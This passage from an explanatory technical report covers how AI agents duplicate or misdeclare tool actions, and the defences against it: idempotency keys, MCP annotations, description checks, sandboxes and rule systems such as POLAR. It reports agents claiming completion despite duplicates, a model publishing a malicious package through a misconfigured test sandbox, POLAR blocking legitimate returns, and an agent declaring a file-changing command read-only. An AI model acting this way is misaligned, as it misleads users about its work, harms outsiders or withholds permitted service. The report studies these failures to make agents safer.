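Lookups may also lag behind the real state by λ. Li's exact result is that the agent creates a duplicate whenever the delay is longer than T + λ. If lookups are up to date, an agent that checks and pays again after ten minutes avoids a duplicate when the original payment takes five minutes, but pays twice when it takes eleven.

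If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can avoid this problem by waiting that long, plus λ, before checking. But few services publish such a limit.

Li also shows that a key makes the check unnecessary if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then keep sending the request with the same key until the service confirms it. The payment happens exactly once, even if the original request was late or arrived twice, because the service won't carry out the same key's request again and the agent doesn't stop until it gets a confirmation.

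The proof assumes that the service eventually confirms the request and remembers the key until then. Stripe's 24-hour limit and its saved server errors can each break this assumption.

### How often agents repeat an action by mistake

Li measured the problem with LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Nine models worked on 12 kinds of tasks, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. Li ran 25,930 attempts at these tasks and introduced one of 12 faults into most of them. The faults included timeouts, misleading server errors and batches that stopped halfway. A record of every change the services made showed whether each action had happened exactly once.

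These are the results for the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Fault | Can the agent find out by checking at once? | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The call times out, but the action has happened | Usually | 0.5% |
| The service reports an error, but the action has happened | Usually | 8% |
| The call times out, and the action happens 90 seconds after the request | No | 56% |
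| The network delivers the request twice | Only after the damage, and no error prompts a check | 74% |

The strongest models don't treat a timeout as proof of failure, and they usually check whether the call went through before trying again. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of episodes with a lost reply and 47% of those with a misleading error. But checking helps much less when a request arrives late, and hardly at all when it is delivered twice, where all six strong models had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%.

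In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5's call to announce a software release on LinkedIn timed out. It checked the list of posts, posted the announcement again and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared too. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked a human operator instead of reposting, which avoided the duplicate.

Waiting a little before resending doesn't prevent duplicates either. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using lookups with a documented lag. They counted that lag from the error, but should have counted it from when the original request would take effect, which they didn't know.

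Surprisingly, agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check a call's outcome. The rate was 13%, compared with 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with one that lagged. Agents without a lookup asked the operator in 87% of episodes, whereas those with one trusted it even when it couldn't show a late request. These results don't mean that developers should remove lookups, because the simulated operator always knew the truth and a real one might have to make the same inconclusive check.

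A tool's description mattered when it gave the agent new facts. Removing the statements about how far lookups lag raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% in matched episodes. Adding a warning that each action was not idempotent didn't lower the rate, which was 24% with the warning. This fits Kovalenko and Redchych's finding that short effect labels barely change what models do.

Every task in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking the agent to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. Few real users would add such a sentence, so the main results may understate how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

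### What keys change

Only two of LIMBO's eleven kinds of non-idempotent action originally accepted a key. Li then made all eleven accept one, mentioned the new argument in the tool descriptions, and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, without being told to.

Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys incorrectly. None of the 432 late requests that an agent resent with its original key led to a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent sent no key the first time, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both led to duplicates. A client can prevent these mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt, whatever the model writes.

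Li also compared keys with waiting. In this experiment, late requests took effect after anything from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Approach | Episodes with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes before checking | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour before checking | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

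When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes was enough in 99% of episodes. So waiting works well for a service with a short, known limit on delays, but poorly if a few requests take hours. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays, which Li chose.

Some clients make the problem worse by automatically repeating failed calls. When Li added this common feature, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The client created the duplicate before the model learned of any error.

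A safety feature can also increase duplicate calls. Li tested a software layer that checked for an earlier result before letting the agent repeat a call, and that notified the model it would do so. The layer couldn't detect late requests any better than the model could. But with this assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about late requests less often (3% of episodes instead of 12%), and its duplicate rate for them rose from 50% to 71%.

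The choice of client otherwise made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had almost the same duplicate rates as a minimal program running the same models.

Users would seldom have learned about the duplicates. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes that contained one, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. After the caterer's payment times out, an honest report would be, "I tried to pay the caterer €600 but got no answer. The payment may still go through, and I haven't tried again." The agents also didn't seem more careful when an action was irreversible. They re-sent emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of episodes and repeated reversible actions without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

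LIMBO's services are simulated, though Li modelled them on documented services such as Stripe. Li planned the main experiment in advance but added the tests with keys on every action later, so those tests are more exploratory. The size of the improvement and the proof behind it still make a strong case for keys.

### Changing only the interface

*Callability Is Not Operability* studies the same question with AFT-Bench, a benchmark whose runs come in pairs. The two runs in a pair have the same task, starting data, model, agent program and failure, and differ only in the agent's interface to the tool. If only one of them creates a duplicate, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

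In the test for duplicates, the service completes an action but its reply is lost. With the plain interface, the agent gets a timeout. The improved interface identifies the intended action, so the service can recognise a repeat. Across 72 pairs with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, the improved interface reduced the rate of duplicates by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

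The 50.0-point reduction in unsafe actions mentioned earlier comes from a different test, in which the improved interface rejects actions based on outdated information. The benchmark counts stopping or refusing as correct in these cases. If it rewarded only completed tasks, it would penalise the agent for the safest choice.

A smaller experiment used a real SQLite database instead of an in-memory simulation. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the improved ones produced none.

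These figures measure how well a mechanism works after the relevant failure, not how often that failure occurs. Every run in the duplicate test included a lost reply, which is rare in ordinary use. If one reply in 1,000 were lost and the mechanism worked equally well, it would prevent about six duplicates in 10,000 calls. That could be well worth the effort for a payment service, but perhaps not for a to-do list tool.

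AFT-Bench also tested an interface that lets the agent verify a task's result before reporting it. This reduced false reports by 27.8 points overall, but the reduction ranged from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously. A better model can therefore make up for some weaknesses in an interface, but it can't distinguish a lost request from a late one if both look the same.

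### Eight ways a task can go wrong

A task can also end badly even when every call succeeds and every reply arrives. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 to book a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but they cost €1,600 together. The agent gives up on the trip and cancels the hotel, but it can't get a refund for the flight, so the user has paid €900 and has no trip.

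This is one of eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov describe. For each, they work out what a tool must offer for a client to prevent it.

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a payment after a timeout and pays twice | An idempotency key |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes a payment worked and closes the order, but it failed | A way to query the payment's status |
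| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never went through | A status query, or a refund tool that checks first |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons the trip but can't refund the flight | A declared way to undo the booking, or a temporary hold |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the company approves it, and approval is then denied | A preview, or a hold until approval |
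| Contaminated result | Invitations name a room, but the agent then cancels the reservation | A way to track which actions depend on the reservation |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one document | Rules for the order of changes, or a program that enforces one |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it | Control over when the supplier can see the offer |

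Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensation all begin with an unknown outcome. After a payment call times out, the agent can repeat the payment, assume it worked or try to refund it, and each choice is wrong in at least one case. If the agent abandons the task without a refund, it may leave an unwanted payment behind. Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a client can't both finish the task and rule out these errors unless the tool provides a reliable way to find out what happened.

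For the trip, the agent could have asked for both prices before booking anything. If prices could change, it could also have placed temporary holds on the flight and the hotel, added up the prices, and then confirmed both or let the holds expire. To use a hold safely, the agent needs to know how long the hold lasts, what happens when it expires, and who can see it in the meantime.

Even with holds on both bookings, the agent could confirm the flight and then crash before confirming the hotel. To prevent this, both companies' tools would have to support a shared procedure in which each company first guarantees that it can complete its booking, then completes it only after both have given that guarantee. Independent airlines and hotels seldom offer this to an agent, so a more practical precaution is to confirm the refundable booking before the non-refundable one.

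### What MCP's annotations leave out

Of MCP's four annotations, `idempotentHint` comes closest to expressing one of the capabilities in the table, but it can't indicate that a tool accepts a key. If the key is optional, a call is safe to repeat only if it includes one, and a single true-or-false value can't express that condition. MCP also has no annotation for a status query or a hold.

An MCP extension called Tasks partly addresses unknown outcomes. For a long-running job, the server returns a handle that the client can use later to check whether the job has finished. But if the connection breaks before the client receives the handle, the outcome is still unknown. Cancelling the job doesn't undo whatever it has already done.

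A developer can provide the missing information in the tool's arguments and description. For `pay_invoice`, the description could read:

```text
Pays an invoice from the team's account. Requires an
idempotency_key. To repeat a payment after an error or timeout,
use the same key. The service remembers keys for 24 hours.
To find out whether a payment went through, call get_payment
with the key. "Not found" can mean it is still in progress.
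To return the money, call refund_payment. The bank keeps its fee.
```

A model can follow this, but a client would need special code for each tool written this way. Li therefore proposes that MCP add a standard argument for keys, a declared status query for every tool that changes something, and documented limits on delays. Trofimov and Novikov also want standard declarations that any client can use. None of the six agent systems they compared covers all eight anomalies, and those that offer some protection rely on information their developers add for each tool.

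### Undoing a call doesn't undo its consequences

Programmers use "compensation" for an action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund. Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. If the assistant pays the caterer twice and gets one payment refunded, the team may still lose a bank fee or be short of money for a few days. For this reason, LIMBO counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Sah and colleagues also distinguish "compensatable" effects from reversible ones.

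Compensation can also come too early. Suppose the payment is still in progress when the assistant tries to cancel it. The refund tool finds no payment and returns an error, the assistant concludes there is nothing to refund, and a minute later the money leaves the account. A tool could prevent this by recording the cancellation and rejecting the payment when it arrives. Otherwise, the assistant has to find out what happened to the payment before it can safely refund it.

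Other people's reactions are harder still to undo. Suppose the assistant uses `send_update` to announce the wrong date for next year's fair, and a member buys a non-refundable train ticket. The assistant can send a correction, and some mail systems might let it delete the original message from every inbox. Neither gets the member's money back, because the assistant can't reverse someone else's purchase.

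The developer of `send_update` should state in the tool's description whether "can be undone" means cancelling a message before it is sent or deleting it after delivery. If the tool waits 30 seconds before sending, the user can prevent every consequence by cancelling during that time. Deleting a delivered message removes the text but not the effects of someone having read it.

In some tasks, the agent can't hold the action back. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user. It can't learn how the other side will respond to an offer without sending one. The user can still limit the risk by deciding beforehand which offers they are willing to honour.

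## Checking and enforcing what a tool declares

A declaration can be false for at least three reasons. Suppose `delete_project` has `readOnlyHint: true`:

- The author lied, so that clients would run the deletion without asking the user.
- The author made an honest mistake, perhaps by copying the annotations from `list_tasks` and forgetting to change them.
- The label used to be true. The tool once listed the projects that were ready for deletion, and a later version deletes them.

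The user loses the project in each case, but the remedies differ. Reviewing the tool before release can catch a mistake, but catching a later change requires repeated reviews. A client that doesn't trust the author needs limits that apply regardless of the label.

### Hints and contracts

A client uses `readOnlyHint` mainly to decide whether it can skip a confirmation, so the hint is useful only if the client trusts it. But a client can act on `destructiveHint: true` from any server, because a false warning does little harm.

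The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol distinguish between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which software enforces. In their view, hints work best when they stay useful even if some servers provide incorrect ones. A field that is valuable only when it is true should be a contract, enforced by the software that grants permissions, carries the messages or runs the tool.

This test, applied strictly, counts against `readOnlyHint` itself. The maintainers advise using hints to make a client more convenient and basing its safety guarantees on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

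### Comparing the description with the code

*Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't enforce a match between a tool's description and its code, even though servers often run with broad privileges. If the code is public, a reviewer can compare the two. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a program called DCIChecker. It collects a tool's description and the code behind it, then asks a language model whether they are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations.

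Asking both questions helps a lot. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, asking only the first question found just 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full method found 97%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

DCIChecker examined 17,030 tools with descriptions, all from servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 of them (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found five mismatches among 200 tools that DCIChecker had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 in total, which would bring the share to around 13%.

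Most of the flagged descriptions misrepresented what the tool was for, often by claiming features that the code lacked. In about a quarter of cases, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. That is fewer than 3% of the tools examined, though some of the other mismatches also involved unexpected changes. These are real examples:

| What the description claims | What the code does |
|---|---|
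| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database | Runs any SQL command and saves the changes |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Converts a local PDF file to Markdown | Uploads the file to an outside service |

The code doesn't show whether the exchange tool's developer was dishonest or planned a confirmation and never built it. Either way, a client that relied on the description could skip its own prompt, and the tool would then run without asking the user. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 90% of destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation, so clients shouldn't expect the server to ask.

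These mismatches concern descriptions, not annotations. Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations but called no tools, so neither study shows how many read-only labels are false. Many tools have no label to check. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 servers that users install on their own computers, a type Trofimov and Novikov had left out. Fewer than half started and connected properly, and 58.8% of the tools on the working servers had no safety annotations.

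An accurate description can still omit an important detail. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) gives the example of a tool that prepares local files for another program, but whose description doesn't specify which folders the tool may use. The code can match this description and still read a folder that contains the user's passwords.

### Running the tool in a test environment

A tester can also run the tool and see what it changes. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared this with automated code analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code analysis detected both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. Running the servers in a sandbox detected all seven. A better parser might have narrowed this gap, but a test run works for any programming language.

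A tester can check a declared effect by saving the state before and after each call, as in CAREFUL-Bench, and comparing the difference with the declaration. *StateForge* (2026), a system that builds simulated tools for training agents, applies this test automatically. Reads must leave the state unchanged, and writes must stay within their declared scope. The system discards any faulty environment it can't repair. If the footprint of `delete_project` listed only the project and its attachments, a test like this would show that the tool also removes backups.

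*EPISTEME* (2026) makes a similar comparison while a coding agent is working. Here the model declares the purpose of each call, such as a read-only experiment or a cleanup. The program that runs the agent records which files changed and checks whether the changes contradict the declaration. In one example, the model declared a `sed` command to be a read-only experiment, but the command changed a test file. The wording of a command can't prove a contradiction, because `rm` changes nothing if the file doesn't exist, and a Python script can overwrite files without containing any suspicious word. The check runs after the call, so it can expose a false declaration but can't prevent the change.

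Testing can't prove that a read-only label is correct, however many runs are harmless, although a single observed change disproves it. If a tool deletes something on one call in 200, a tester who makes 100 random calls has about a 39% chance of seeing a deletion.

### Inferring effects from documentation and records

Software can also draft the missing declarations. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, use a language model to infer a "contract" for each tool, which covers what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and, optionally, what it costs. (This contract is a description, not a rule that software enforces.) The method has three steps:

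1. Collect the tool's name, description, argument schema and documentation, along with records of the state before and after past calls.
2. Have the model write a contract based on this evidence.
3. Translate the contract into a fixed vocabulary and reject any invalid entries.

Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 synthetic tools with known contracts. Documentation alone left gaps. For example, it suggested that a calendar search produced a list of events, when the next tool needed the ID of one event. Records of past calls showed that the search supplied this ID.

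They then used the contracts to decide which tool an agent should see at each step of a task. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation, the agent would have seen the right tool in 84% of 283 steps. Adding the records raised this to 100%. In another test, with four models and 102 tasks, agents completed 98% of tasks with inferred contracts and 99% with the correct ones. Agents that saw all 100 tools at once completed 77.5%.

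These results support using the contracts to choose tools more than using them to warn users. Most of the inferred "effects" are things a later step needs, such as an event ID, rather than losses such as deleted backups. The risk labels are more relevant to warnings, but those based on documentation were right only about two thirds of the time. The records came mostly from successful runs of simulated tools, so they would seldom show rare damage. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share something.

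### Checking again when a tool changes

An accurate label can become false over time. *ETDI* (2025) points out that once a user has approved a tool, clients typically don't recheck its full definition before each call. A changed definition may therefore not trigger a new request for approval.

Such changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had published more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. About 41% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, such as rewriting the description or moving to another host while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless, since improving the wording of a description also counts. But the registry doesn't store tool specifications, so someone who monitors only the registry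 can't see that a tool's annotations have changed.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found a much slower rate of change, with only 3.3% of servers changing their registry description within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan counted several kinds of change over a longer period and left out servers with a single version. Bharti's figure covers only the registry's short summary of each server, so tool specifications may change faster or slower.

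Bharti also shows that re-checking just the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of later description changes among known servers, and none among new ones. Bharti instead recommends re-checking a description whenever its hash changes, and checking the whole registry regularly. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any edit produces a different one.

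A client could use the same method for tool specifications. It would store a hash of the whole specification when the user approves the tool, and compare that with a hash of the current specification each time it connects. If the hash has changed, the client would show the user what is different and ask for approval again.

However, a tool's code can change while its specification stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this by recording a trusted tool's answers to a set of test calls and repeating some of those calls later. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools gave different answers, although the researchers had fixed the version numbers. In a separate test that replaced tools with altered copies, the check reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16.

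This method can't detect side effects that don't appear in a tool's response. For example, `delete_project` could start deleting backups too and still return "Project deleted". The client would also need a disposable project to test the tool on.

### Limiting what a tool can do

Some controls prevent a change even if nobody has noticed that the label is false. A database administrator can create a role that can read data but not change it, and give the tool only that role's credentials. If the "safe" salaries tool had used such a role, the database would have refused any command to change a salary. But the service has to support this kind of limit. At PocketOS, the owner apparently couldn't have restricted the agent's token to certain operations.

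Some servers, such as GitHub's, have a read-only mode that removes the write tools. This mode relies on the server's developer to label each tool correctly as read or write, so it works best with read-only credentials.

A sandbox limits which files and networks a tool can reach, but only if someone has set it up correctly. *ETAS* (2026), which proposes a programming language for agents, cites a cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported. The testers had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the public internet reachable. The model published a malicious software package that affected people outside the test.

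Names and settings can mislead too. *ETAS* mentions a read-only code review in Codex that created an image outside the project's folder, and an option called `--show-diffs` that modified files when a user wanted only a list of proposed changes. Before relying on such a setting, the user should try a harmless write and check that it fails.

### POLAR's test for reversibility

Another approach is to apply rules before each call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that blocks a state-changing call unless it can find a way to undo it. Someone who knows the service first writes down how each tool's changes can be reversed. POLAR then checks these rules against the current data and gives the call a score from 0 to 1:

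| How the change can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call reverses it exactly | The rule author's confidence, up to 1 |
| Another call reverses it if a condition holds | The same confidence, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another call makes up for it at a loss, such as a cancellation fee | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| It can't, because the call uses something up | 0 |
| It can't, because the effect reaches outside the service | 0 |

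Suppose an agent wants to make a booking that it could cancel for a fee. If the author's confidence is 0.95 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. This is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the booking can go ahead. If undoing an action takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only one improved at the shop. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's score at the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

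One possible reason is that POLAR blocked irreversible changes that users may have wanted. It stopped GPT-OSS-120B from processing returns of delivered goods 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers often have good reasons to request both. Asking the user would make more sense here than refusing. POLAR has a setting for this, but Kang and colleagues couldn't verify its results.

They also stress that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. The gains may not come from searching for a way to undo each call. With the model they studied most closely, a simplified version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change at the airline raised the score by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080. Weaker models may have benefited simply from being stopped more often.

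### Why labels on single tools miss combined risks

Suppose the project assistant can also search the user's email and open web pages. Both tools are correctly labelled read-only, and `send_update` is labelled, also correctly, as reaching outside parties. Together they give the agent the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, but no single label shows this because each describes only one tool.

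Private data can also leak without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the assistant reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The user wanted the colleagues to know that the meeting had moved, but not the reason.

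*Cordon* (2026) explains that checking each call can't solve this, because a checker can't reliably allow an acceptable history and stop a harmful one if the two look identical to it. For example, an email that mentions the appointment looks the same whether the user asked the assistant to explain or the assistant copied the detail from a private event.

Doshi and colleagues would therefore attach labels to data as well as tools. They propose that MCP require at least three: what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. Software outside the agent would then apply four kinds of rules:

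| Kind of rule | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|
| Block | Don't let private data reach an email |
| Require | After changing an event, email everyone attending |
| Allow | Send each person the first such email without asking the user |
| Confirm | Ask the user whether to include private information |

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule an event and notify people. This shows that the rules work in a formal model if the labels are correct, but not how well they work in a real product. For tools from outside a company, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

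Simple rules can also be too strict. An inbox contains both private data and untrusted text, so a client that tracks only these two labels might ask for approval before every email the agent sends after reading a message. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email, which would let the client ask less often.

### Does enforcement make labels unnecessary?

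If a tool never needs to change anything and the database refuses every write, a read-only label seems to add nothing. But `delete_project` needs permission to delete, and that permission doesn't stop it from deleting the summer fair when the user meant the spring fair. The user still has to check that it's the right project, and needs to know that the backups will be deleted too.

Rules also need information about effects. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that systems such as POLAR and the one proposed by Doshi and colleagues all depend on already having it. POLAR's list of ways to undo each call is a set of declarations, and if the list's author forgets that a call has an irreversible effect, POLAR may let the call through.

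A client can enforce a label by using it to set the tool's permissions. For example, it could give read-only credentials to a tool labeled `readOnlyHint: true`. The tool would work normally if the label were accurate, but if it tried to delete something, the deletion would fail and the error would alert the user to the false label. This works only where the user or their company controls the credentials. If someone else runs the server and keeps the data there, the client can refuse to make a call but can't limit what the call does.
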